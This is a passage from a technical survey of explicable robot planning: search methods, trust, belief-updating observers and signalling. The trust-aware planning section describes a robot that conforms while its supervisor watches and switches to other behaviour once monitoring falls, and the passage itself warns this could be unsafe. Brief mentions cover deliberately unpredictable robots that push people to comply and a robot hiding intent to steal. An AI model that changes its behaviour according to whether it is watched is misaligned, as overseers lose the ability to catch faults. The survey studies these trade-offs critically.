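When policies are compared in every state, there may be no single best one. Suppose a robot passes two junctions, its best possible return is 100 from each, and δ = 0.95, so it can lose at most 5. A detour at either junction loses 3, so from the first junction it can take only one of them. In the observer's model, the first detour adds 10 to the return and the second adds 8. Taking the first is better for a robot that starts at the first junction, and taking the second is better for one that starts at the second. Both policies therefore belong to the Pareto set, which compares returns from different states rather than trading cost against explicability, since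 δ has already settled that trade-off.

### Pruning, exact search and greedy search

A small problem with 16 states and four actions in each has 4¹⁶ policies, more than four billion. Hanni and colleagues first remove hopeless actions. Let Q*(s, a) be the return in the robot's model from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The planner keeps a only if

Q*(s, a) ≥ δ · V_R*(s).

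If an action takes performance below the allowed minimum even with the best possible continuation, no policy that uses it can be acceptable. A policy whose actions all pass this test can still fall below the minimum, since several small losses can add up to a large one.

The exact method, Policy Descent Tree search, then works as follows:

1. Start with the robot's optimal policy.
2. Change the action in one state to another action that is no better in the robot's model. By a standard theorem, the new policy's return is then no higher in any state.
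3. If the new policy falls below the floor in any state, drop it and everything that would follow from it. Further changes of this kind cannot raise its return.
4. Otherwise, keep it for further changes, and add it to the current set of best policies unless a policy in that set beats it in the observer's model. Remove any that it beats.
5. Repeat until no policies are left to change.

The search finds every member of the Pareto set. From any suboptimal policy, at least one single change towards the optimal policy does not lower the return in the robot's model. A series of such changes therefore leads from any policy in the set to the optimal one, and the search follows that series in reverse. No policy in the series has a lower return than the one the search ends at, so if that policy is above the floor, they all are.

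Policy Ascent Greedy search also starts with the robot's optimal policy. It goes through the states and switches to any action that is at least as good in the observer's model, as long as the policy stays above the floor in every state. It stops when no such switch is left and returns one policy. The table shows both methods, with pruning, on a small grid beside a cliff.

| δ | Policies examined, exact | Minutes, exact | Policies in the Pareto set | Policies examined, greedy | Minutes, greedy |
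|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 256 | 0.3 | 1 | 9 | 0.01 |
| 0.95 | 2,816 | 1.7 | 1 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 0.93 | 7,424 | 4.3 | 1 | 17 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | about 149,000 | 90.3 | 3 | 19 | 0.01 |
| 0.85 | about 274,000 | 164.2 | 3 | 19 | 0.01 |

Pruning cut the exact search by two thirds at δ = 0.95 but by only about 12% at 0.90, so it helps least when the search is largest. For larger problems, Hanni and colleagues grouped similar states and required the same action throughout each group. This reduced the number of policies for a 4-by-100 cliff grid from 4³⁰¹ to 4¹⁰. The guarantees hold only if the same action is appropriate for every state in a group.

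Hanni and colleagues state that the greedy method always returns a member of the Pareto set. Their proof assumes that if a better acceptable policy exists, the search can make progress towards it by changing one action. This invented example shows that the assumption can fail. A robot enters room 1 or room 2 with equal probability, for a reward of −50. In room 1 it can work quickly, for a return of 100, or neatly, for 95. In room 2 it can finish there, for 190, or collect 100 and move on to room 1. The observer values neat work at 10, finishing in room 2 at 8, and everything else at 0. With δ = 0.95, the expected return from the start must be at least 95.

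| Policy | Return from the start, robot's model | Observer's model: from the start | From room 1 | From room 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick; move on (optimal) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quick; finish in room 2 | 95 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Neat; finish in room 2 | 92.5 | 9 | 10 | 8 |
| Neat; move on | 95 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the greedy search examines room 2 first, it switches to finishing there. It then cannot switch to neat work, because the return would fall to 92.5, and switching back to moving on would lower the observer's return. So it stops, although the policy in the last row is acceptable and better from every starting point. If it examines room 1 first, it finds that policy at once. Running the search several times with the states in different orders would reduce the risk of missing such a policy and take little extra computation.

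### Could either search be an anytime method?

Both searches start from an acceptable policy, so a robot could interrupt either one and still have a policy that is safe according to its own model. The greedy search is close to an anytime algorithm, since no switch makes the policy worse in the observer's model, but it soon stops improving. The exact search keeps a set of the best policies so far and can improve it for hours, though nothing guides it to the more explicable policies first. It would be sensible to combine them by running the greedy search for a second and using its result as the exact search's first incumbent.

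The planner could also bound the incumbent's error by finding the best policy in the observer's model that uses only the actions left after pruning. This is an ordinary planning problem. No acceptable policy can have a higher return in that model, so further search can improve on the incumbent's return by at most the difference between the two. Hanni and colleagues report only total running times and do not test either search this way.

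*Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) describes a planner for continuous motion that keeps trajectories with different trade-offs in a single search tree and refines them all as it runs. A similar search over plan cost and explicability would let the designer choose a limit after seeing the options, whereas Safe Explicable Planning requires the designer to set the limit, δ, at the start.

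### What a fraction of a negative return means

Setting the limit as a fraction δ of the best return is reasonable when returns are positive. If the best return is 94 and δ is 0.9, the robot must achieve at least 84.6. But if every action has a negative reward and reaching the goal earns nothing, returns are negative. With a best return of −10 and the same δ, the rule requires at least −9, which even the optimal policy cannot achieve. Because the rule applies in every state, if even one state has a negative best return, no policy is acceptable unless δ is 1.

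The fraction also depends on the size of the final reward. For one cliff grid, Hanni and colleagues suggest setting δ by dividing the return of the longest sensible detour, 90, by the best return, 94, which gives about 0.957. If the reward for reaching the goal were 1,000 instead of 100, the same two routes would return 990 and 994, and a δ of 0.957 would allow a loss of about 43 instead of 4.

An absolute allowance avoids both problems. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines acceptable policies as those within ε of the best return, so if ε is 2 and the best return is −10, any policy with a return of at least −12 is acceptable. A designer would still have to choose ε, but its meaning is clear when it is in units such as minutes or metres.

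### The cliff, the wumpus and the vase

In the cliff tests, the robot could walk safely along the edge, but the observer thought it might slip and expected it to keep as far away as possible. The safe explicable policies took routes in between. In another simulation, the robot had to collect gold coins and leave a cave while avoiding a monster called a wumpus. The optimal policy collected both available coins and stayed close to the wumpus, while the observer expected the robot to keep its distance and leave with one coin. With δ = 0.90, the exact search found 197 policies in the Pareto set. The researchers picked the one that stayed farthest from the wumpus on average. It took a longer route but still collected both coins.

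They also ran the greedy method on a Kinova MOVO robot that had to bring a napkin to someone at a table. A vase of water stood in the way. The robot's optimal behaviour was to put the napkin beside the vase, away from the person, but the person expected it next to the plate. With δ = 0.85, the robot drove around to the person and placed the napkin by the plate. With δ = 0.80, it moved the vase aside and then delivered the napkin. In the robot's model, moving the vase has a 5% chance of tipping it over, so the lower floor allowed a riskier action.

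In all these tests, the researchers wrote the observer's model themselves, and nobody rated the behaviour. The results show that the method follows the model it is given, but not whether people would find a robot that moves their vase more explicable than one that leaves the napkin out of reach.

### Separating safety from task performance

A single floor does not distinguish between kinds of loss, such as a spilled glass and a slow delivery. *Safe Explicable Policy Search* (Hanni, Montaño and Zhang, 2025) sets one limit for safety and another for lost task performance. In its example of a car joining a motorway, the car's objective is to save energy by waiting for a large gap, while the passenger expects it to merge as soon as possible. A minimum distance from other cars would make an early merge safe, but the car might still accelerate and brake hard to achieve it. The limit on lost task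 performance rules that out.

The method maximises the surrogate reward from Explicable Policy Search under two kinds of limit:

maximise the expected total of u(s, a), subject to
return on the robot's task ≥ d₀, and
expected total of each safety cost Cᵢ ≤ dᵢ.

The designer sets d₀ and each dᵢ as absolute amounts, so negative returns cause no difficulty. But these limits apply to the average over the robot's possible starting states, not to every state, so the guarantee is weaker than the floor in Safe Explicable Planning.

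Hanni and colleagues also drop the two terms that reward randomness. The robot then aims for the most expected behaviour it can produce instead of matching the observer's probabilities. In the earlier example, it would always go left.

The method works with continuous states and actions, such as steering angles, where listing policies is impossible. It builds on constrained policy optimisation, which improves a policy through many small updates. Each update estimates how a small change would affect the objective and the limits, then takes the best step that should stay within the limits. If the current policy breaks a limit, the next update only reduces the violation. Hanni and colleagues derived an exact solution for the update with two limits, one on task performance and one on safety.

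In the first simulation, a robot had to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas. The observer did not know about the hazards but thought some boxes in the way were fragile. A robot trained only on its own task pushed a box aside. Robots trained on the observer's expectations, or on a weighted sum of these and the task, avoided the boxes but drove through the hazards. The robot trained with the new method avoided both. The other three methods had no safety limits, so their violations are unsurprising. The comparison shows that the new method can meet several demands at once, but not that it handles safety better than other constrained methods.

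The second simulation tested the limit on task performance. The robot had to reach a goal without hitting moving obstacles, and the observer expected it to press two buttons on the way. The new method's limits were d₀ = 0 for the task and 2.5 for the total collision cost. Without d₀, the robot pressed both buttons and did poorly on its own task. With a weighted sum in place of d₀, it pressed the nearer button but wandered. With both limits, it pressed the nearer button and went to the goal. The results are averages of three training runs per method. The researchers again supplied the surrogate reward themselves instead of learning it from people.

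A UR5 robot arm then served cups at a table where a glass, represented by an empty plastic bottle, stood in the way. The robot's own optimal behaviour was to leave the cup next to the glass. The user expected it to place the cup nearby, but doing exactly that knocked the glass over. The weighted-sum version picked up the glass and put it elsewhere before delivering the cup. The new method gently pushed the glass aside and delivered the cup with fewer movements. The researchers did not test whether people would be happy to see a robot push a glass across the table.

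The two limits can also conflict so badly that the search fails. Hanni and colleagues suggest relaxing the task limit in that case, but they do not know how to cap the relaxation. Because the safety limits hold only on average, individual runs can still break them.

### If the robot's objective is wrong

Every method in this section measures lost performance in the robot's model, which is reasonable if the model is right. The delivery robot's model, however, leaves out the risk of a spill. Separate trips for the drink and the device cost 40% more than a joint trip, so a limit of 20% above the optimal cost, though meant to keep the robot safe, would force it to put the drink next to the electronics. A separate safety limit could prevent this, but only if the designer has thought of the danger.

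*Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) instead considers that the robot's objective may be wrong, because people write it based on their own, possibly mistaken, picture of the robot. In the paper's example, a user asks a household robot for tea, expecting it to climb a ladder to fetch the good leaves, but it uses the poor leaves nearby. The robot cannot follow the expected plan because it cannot climb ladders, but that plan shows that the user wanted good tea. The robot should therefore try to match the outcome the user expected, though not necessarily the behaviour.

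When people state a goal, they may also leave out things they consider unavoidable. Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, describe a tourist who asks for a route to a museum without knowing that the city has a metro, and so expects to cross the river and pass through the centre. Safe Explicable Planning would choose this scenic route to match the tourist's mistaken expectations only if it were nearly as fast. But seeing these places may be part of the tourist's goal. The paper's method asks the user about such places when the robot cannot include them all.

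Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) generalise the argument in *Expectation Alignment*. They define a person's expectations as limits on how often the robot visits certain states, requiring it never to visit some and to visit others at least sometimes. A reward is misspecified if maximising it in the robot's model can break any of these expectations. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) had treated the written reward as evidence of a true reward, which it tried to infer. Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that a single true reward may not exist. For example, if a person confuses the switch that leads to a safe state with the one that leads to an unsafe state, any reward that looks right to them will make the robot press the wrong switch.

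This example depends on attaching the reward to the switches, because a reward for reaching the safe state would work in both models. The wider point still holds, since designers do reward steps they believe lead to the goal.

The algorithm works backwards from the written reward. It treats states that no optimal policy visits in the observer's model as possibly forbidden, and states that every optimal policy visits in that model as possible goals. The robot looks for a policy in its own model that avoids all the possibly forbidden states and reaches all the possible goals, and asks the person about particular states if it cannot find one. On five kinds of grid world, it asked between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average and took less than four minutes. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which could not ask questions, violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. A program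 answered the questions, so the tests do not show how well people would answer them.

The algorithm relies on the person's view of what should happen and the robot's model of how the world works. This works in the sleety motorway example, where the drivers were wrong about the brakes but right that the car should not crash. It also works for the delivery robot, which would carry the cup and the device on separate trips because no expected plan puts both on one tray.

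But the algorithm ignores the robot's costs when it chooses among policies that meet the expectations. Even if the cup had a tight lid, the robot would make separate trips, and it would never ask about them because it could meet the expectation without asking. A cost limit could be used to trigger that question, so that when the expected behaviour exceeds the limit, the robot asks whether the cup and the device really have to be carried separately.

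## Observers whose expectations change

The methods so far keep the observer's model fixed, except for those that explain the robot's plan. But people also learn about a robot by watching it. A supervisor who sees a robot take a detour around a fire will probably guess that heat can damage it, and will expect it to avoid the next fire too.

### Learning from each action

In *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming*, Hanni and Zhang describe a robot that must collect four valuables, A to D, from a burning building. The supervisor doesn't know that the robot is sensitive to heat, and expects it to take the shortest route, in the order D, C, A, B. The robot's optimal plan is C, D, A, B, which avoids a long corridor beside the fire but later uses a short passage near it. A supervisor who has learned from the first detour that the robot avoids fire will find the short passage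 odd. A third plan, C, D, B, A, avoids both the corridor and the passage. It is slightly worse than the optimal plan but fits what the supervisor has just learned.

Finding such plans is called active explicable planning. The planner begins with a probability for each model the observer might have, and maximises

E(π) − λ · c(π), where E(π) = (1/T) · Σₜ Σ_M bₜ(M) · pₜ(M).

Here T is the number of actions, λ is a weight, and bₜ(M) is the probability that the observer holds model M at step t. The last term, pₜ(M), is the probability that an observer with model M expects the robot's action at that step. To compute it, the planner generates low-cost plans from the current state in M, assigns higher probabilities to the lower-cost ones, and adds up the probabilities of those that begin with the robot's action.

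Suppose the supervisor thinks there is a 20% chance that the robot is sensitive to heat. A supervisor who was sure of this would expect the robot to start with C with probability 0.9, and one who was sure of the opposite would expect it with probability 0.1. When the robot does start with C, the probability of heat sensitivity rises to

0.2 · 0.9 / (0.2 · 0.9 + 0.8 · 0.1) ≈ 0.69.

If the same two probabilities apply to the later detour, the supervisor now expects it with probability 0.69 · 0.9 + 0.31 · 0.1 ≈ 0.65. Without the first observation, the probability would be 0.26.

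Hanni and Zhang's own update is more gradual, because the observer first forms a temporary model from the new action and then revises the old one. Taken literally, their formulas also score each action using beliefs the observer has already revised in response to it. In the example, starting with C would then score 0.65 instead of 0.26, so a surprising action would be scored as less surprising than it was.

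A study with 60 participants tested the method using a taxi that had to collect four of eight guests. Distant guests paid double, but heavy traffic made the farthest of them too costly to fetch. Each of the three schedules was shown to 20 participants, who began with the impression that traffic was light. They saw their schedule one guest at a time and estimated the traffic after each guest.

| Schedule | Distant guests | Payoff | Computed explicability | What participants came to believe |
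|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 2 | 5.2 | 0.123 | Mixed answers |
| Explicable, fixed beliefs | 4 | −2.4 | 0.161 | Light traffic |
| Active explicable | 1 | 4.2 | 0.143 | Heavy traffic |

The active schedule achieved about half of the possible gain in explicability and lost 1.0 in payoff, compared with 7.6 for the fixed-belief schedule. Participants also reported less mental effort with the active schedule than with the optimal schedule (p = 0.016). The evidence that it took less effort than the fixed-belief schedule was weaker (p = 0.064).

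The experiment shows that people revise their beliefs as they watch, although telling them that the taxi had current traffic information encouraged this. The evidence that the active schedule looked sensible is weaker, because the explicability scores came from the formula, not participants' ratings. The schedule with the highest score left people with a false belief about the traffic, so maximising the score does not by itself correct false beliefs.

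The search is harder when the observer's beliefs change, because two routes to the same state can leave the observer with different beliefs. The next action may then score 0.65 after one route and 0.26 after the other, so a planner can't merge routes just because they reach the same state. Scoring also takes more work. With 16 possible models, as in Hanni and Zhang's block-stacking tests, a ten-action plan needs up to 160 sets of candidate plans, one for each model at each step.

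Later actions do not change earlier scores, so an anytime search could still use the upper bound for the share of explicable actions. It would replace the number of explicable actions with the total of the scores so far. Hanni and Zhang compare plans from a set they generate in advance and do not use this bound.

They also assume that the observer sees every action. *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (Shekhar, Favier and Alami, 2024) addresses cases where people leave for a while to do another part of the task. The planner estimates the person's and the robot's beliefs separately and chooses when to communicate. In the burning building, a supervisor who was away during the first detour would have no reason to expect the second.

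### When none of the known models fits

Active explicable planning assumes that the robot's true model is among those the observer considers. A puzzled person may instead conclude that the robot has malfunctioned or is doing something they have not thought of. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, add this possibility as an extra model, M₀, which stands for "none of these". It behaves like a robot acting at random, so every possible behaviour is equally likely under it. Explicability is the probability that one of the known models is right after all:

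explicability(π) = K / [K + P(M₀) · P(π | M₀)],

where K is the sum of P(M) · P(π | M) over the known models. P(M) is the observer's initial belief in a model, and P(π | M) is the probability of the plan if that model is right.

With only one known model, the score falls as the plan's extra cost in that model rises, much as in the older definitions, but it also depends on which other plans exist. Suppose two buildings each have 20 routes to the goal, and in both, the robot's route costs 2 more than the expected route in the observer's model. The observer gives the known model a probability of 0.9, and each extra unit of cost makes a route one fifth as likely. In the second building, five other routes cost only 1 more than the expected route. All the other routes in both buildings cost so much that their probability under the known model is close to zero.

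| | First building | Second building |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the expected route | 1 | 1 |
| Weight of the robot's route | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Total weight of the five routes | About 0 | 5 · 0.2 = 1 |
| Probability of the robot's route, known model | 0.04/1.04 ≈ 0.038 | 0.04/2.04 ≈ 0.020 |
| Probability of the robot's route, M₀ | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Explicability | 0.87 | 0.78 |

The distance from the expected plan is the same in both buildings. The score is lower in the second because the robot has ignored five other good routes as well as the best one.

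Under the formula, adding such routes doesn't always make a plan less explicable, although *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, the earlier version of the work, predicts that it does. If a building has only the expected route and the robot's route, the score is 0.41, and adding the five better routes raises it to 0.55. A random robot would now take the observed route one time in seven instead of one in two, so M₀ becomes a poorer explanation too. With one known model, extra routes lower the score only if they are, on average, more likely under that model than the existing ones.

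*A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* tested the prediction by showing people two nearly identical maps side by side, one with more routes to the goal. The 22 people whose description of the expected route matched the intended one rated the robot's plan 8.2 out of 10 for surprise on the map with more routes and 7.6 on the other (p = 0.04). This result modestly supports the prediction, because the difference is small and the analysis left out 12 of the 34 eligible responses.

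Another test gives clearer evidence that people use something like M₀. Participants saw a robot that might be fetching coffee, fetching mail, or doing something else. It took such a strange path that it could no longer reach the mail, though it could still reach the coffee. Yet 27 of 30 people said it was fetching neither. When a different group saw the robot take a sensible path to the coffee, 28 of 31 said it was fetching coffee.

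A plan's explicability score can go out of date even if the plan and the expected route stay the same. Opening a door elsewhere in the building may be enough. A learned score that uses only the distances to the nearest expected plan would not reflect the change.

### Paying once to change the workspace

Surprise may fade when a robot repeats the same odd behaviour. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest this is partly because the observer forms a new hypothesis that explains the behaviour. *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior* accounts for this fading in the decision whether to change the robot's surroundings. For the restaurant robot that cannot pass between two tables, the change is to add two barriers, which make customers expect the longer route. The restaurant pays for the barriers once, whereas an odd-looking route can puzzle customers on every trip.

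Over T runs, the planner minimises

α · I · (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) + β · C + κ · T · c(π).

I is the plan's inexplicability, C is the cost of the redesign, c(π) is the plan cost, and α, β and κ are weights. Each time the robot repeats the task, the expected surprise is multiplied by γ, so the first term sums I, γI, γ²I and so on. The plan cost stays the same because a detour uses as much energy each time.

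The restaurant demonstration used α = 1, β = 30, κ = 0.25 and γ = 0.9. Suppose each barrier costs 1 and the robot's route is four moves longer than the one customers expect. On the paper's exponential scale, the route's inexplicability is e⁴ ≈ 54.6 without the barriers and 1 with them. The table leaves out plan cost because the robot takes the same route either way.

| Trips | Total without barriers | Total with two barriers |
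|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.6 | 1 + 60 = 61.0 |
| 2 | 1.9 · 54.6 ≈ 103.7 | 1.9 + 60 = 61.9 |
| 10 | 6.51 · 54.6 ≈ 355.6 | 6.5 + 60 = 66.5 |

The barriers are worthwhile only for two or more trips. In the demonstration, the program likewise chose no barriers for one trip and two barriers for ten trips. The calculation assumes that the same customer watches every trip. If ten customers each saw one trip, none would have time to get used to it, and the total without barriers would be 546.

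Repetition can also count against a redesign that lengthens the robot's plan. In one set of delivery problems, observers thought packages could be loaded wherever the truck's driver was. The redesign required the driver to get out first, which added actions to the plan. Suppose a redesign lowers inexplicability by 1 and adds one action per run, with β and κ both at 0.25 and a redesign cost of 1. The benefit over T runs is 10 · (1 − 0.9ᵀ), which never exceeds 10, while the cost is 0.25 + 0.25T. The redesign is therefore worthwhile for up to 38 runs. In the experiment, the program found useful redesigns for a single run but none for 50 runs.

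These results depend heavily on γ, which the researchers chose without measuring how quickly people's surprise fades. If customers stopped noticing the detour after two trips, γ = 0.9 would greatly overstate the value of the barriers.

The search has two levels. The outer level tries combinations of changes to the workspace, and the inner level finds the most explicable plan for each task in the altered workspace. Even six possible barriers allow 64 combinations. When the search reached its 30-minute limit, it returned the best design found so far, as an anytime algorithm would.

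### Conforming until people trust the robot

A robot can also change its behaviour as people get used to it. In *Trust-Aware Planning*, Zahedi, Verma and colleagues (2021) consider a supervisor who can watch the robot or do other work. The less the supervisor trusts the robot, the more often they watch, and the more likely they are to stop a plan that looks wrong. The robot should therefore follow explicable plans at first and switch to optimal ones once the supervisor rarely checks.

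The method treats the choice as a Markov decision process whose states are levels of trust. Let ω be the probability that the supervisor watches at the current level. An explicable plan raises trust by one level. Any other plan raises it with probability 1 − ω, because a supervisor who was not watching sees only that the robot succeeded. If the supervisor watches such a plan, trust stays the same or falls, and it is more likely to fall when the plan is less explicable.

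The expected cost of an inexplicable plan is

(1 − ω) · cost of finishing + ω · cost if the supervisor stops it.

The second cost includes the actions already taken and a penalty for not reaching the goal. In one of the study's tasks, the optimal plan had a cost of 6 and the explicable plan a cost of 12. If being stopped has a cost of 23 and the supervisor watches 72% of the time, the optimal plan has an expected cost of about 18.2, so the explicable plan is better. If the supervisor watches only 23% of the time, the optimal plan's expected cost falls to about 9.9, and it becomes the better choice. The full method also counts the effect on later tasks, because losing trust now leads to more monitoring later.

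For the study, the researchers recruited 79 people, mostly engineering and computer science students, to supervise a simulated robot for ten rounds. In each round, participants could either watch the robot or earn extra points by labelling images. Their monitoring fell from about 72% at the lowest of four trust levels to 23% at the highest. The trust-aware robot used explicable plans at the two lower levels and optimal plans at the two higher ones.

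In the last round, average trust (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.74 for the trust-aware robot, 0.55 for one that chose between the two plans at random, and 0.39 for one that always used optimal plans. A robot that always used explicable plans gained trust somewhat faster than the trust-aware one, but the difference was not significant. The analysis left out people who had watched three rounds or fewer, and these people may have been the most trusting.

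The trust-aware robot's average total cost, including the supervisor's time, was 156, compared with 3,170 for the robot that always used explicable plans. Each trust level had its own task, and nearly all of the difference comes from the task at the highest level, where the explicable plan cost 500 and the optimal plan 19. In the other three tasks, the explicable plan cost at most 17, so ten rounds of these tasks, all with monitoring, would have cost no more than about 200. The study shows that switching to optimal plans can lower the total cost, but the size of the reduction depends on how the researchers assigned tasks to trust levels.

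Switching to optimal plans once people stop watching can also be dangerous. Zahedi and colleagues assume that the robot's model is correct, and they acknowledge that full trust may be unwarranted if it is not. A delivery robot whose model omits the risk of spills would make separate trips while its supervisor watched, then put cups next to electronics once the supervisor stopped. Zahedi and colleagues suggest including a small chance of failure in unmonitored tasks, with a high penalty, so that the robot does not try to win complete trust.

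To plan this way, the robot needs several plans for each task, so an anytime search should keep the best plan at each cost, not just one incumbent. If the observer's beliefs change between tasks, a partial plan that the search discarded because it could not beat the incumbent under the old score might do so under the new one. The planner then has to restore the discarded partial plans or search again.

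Some methods deliberately make the robot unpredictable so that people comply with it over repeated interactions. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) treats this as a trade-off between influence and trust.

### Costly signals when people suspect the robot

Conforming to expectations may not help if people suspect that the robot means harm. Explaining may not help either, because they have no reason to believe the explanation. In *Planning for Signaling in Low-Trust Environments*, Rani, Caglar and Sreedharan (2026) borrow an idea from economics and have the robot take costly actions that show its intentions.

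The example is a cleaning robot in a house with valuables. The owner lists actions the robot must never take in particular states. To measure how threatening the robot's behaviour is, the planner models an agent whose only aim is to break these rules. Let Q(s, a) be the highest return the agent could get after taking action a in state s. If a single theft is worth 10 and each step of delay multiplies its value by 0.9, a theft three steps away gives 10 · 0.9³ ≈ 7.3, and one five steps away gives about 5.9. If Q is 0, the robot can no longer break any rule.

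Rani and colleagues use Q in two ways. With preemptive commitment, the robot gets a large penalty at every step until Q reaches 0, and only then earns its usual reward. It might start by permanently closing the door to the room with the valuables. With legible avoidance, the robot stays away from the valuables throughout. It chooses actions with the lowest possible Q, as long as its return on its own task is at least ℓ, a minimum set by the designer. Like Safe Explicable Planning, legible avoidance limits the loss in performance directly instead of using a weight.

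Computing a commitment took under 50 milliseconds on every test grid, about the same as ordinary planning, while avoidance took between 0.14 and 24.4 seconds. But commitment works only if the robot can make a violation impossible, and two of the four test settings had no door for it to close.

Thirty people then played the caretaker of a valuable item and watched three simulated robots that each behaved differently. They could stop a robot at any time. The ratings run from 1 to 7.

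| Measure | Optimal | Commitment | Avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | 5.03 | 5.00 | 5.57 |
| Reliability | 5.37 | 4.90 | 5.73 |
| Suspected intent to damage the item | 2.40 | 2.47 | 1.40 |
| Overall trust | 4.70 | 4.43 | 4.93 |
| People who stopped the robot | 4 | 8 | 2 |

Avoidance scored significantly better than commitment and optimal behaviour on predictability and suspected intent, but on reliability it scored significantly better only than commitment. Overall trust did not differ significantly among the three. Commitment did no better than optimal behaviour on any of these measures, although of the two signals, only commitment rules out a theft. A robot that planned to steal later could also keep its distance at first, so people's ratings do not show which signal deserves more trust.

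Rani and colleagues think people stopped the committing robot because it had to approach the valuables before it could close the door. To someone who didn't know its plan, this looked like the start of a theft. A planner that scored only the finished plan would miss this problem, because a person may stop the robot before it reaches the door. The search therefore has to score the plan after each action, based on what the observer believes at that point.
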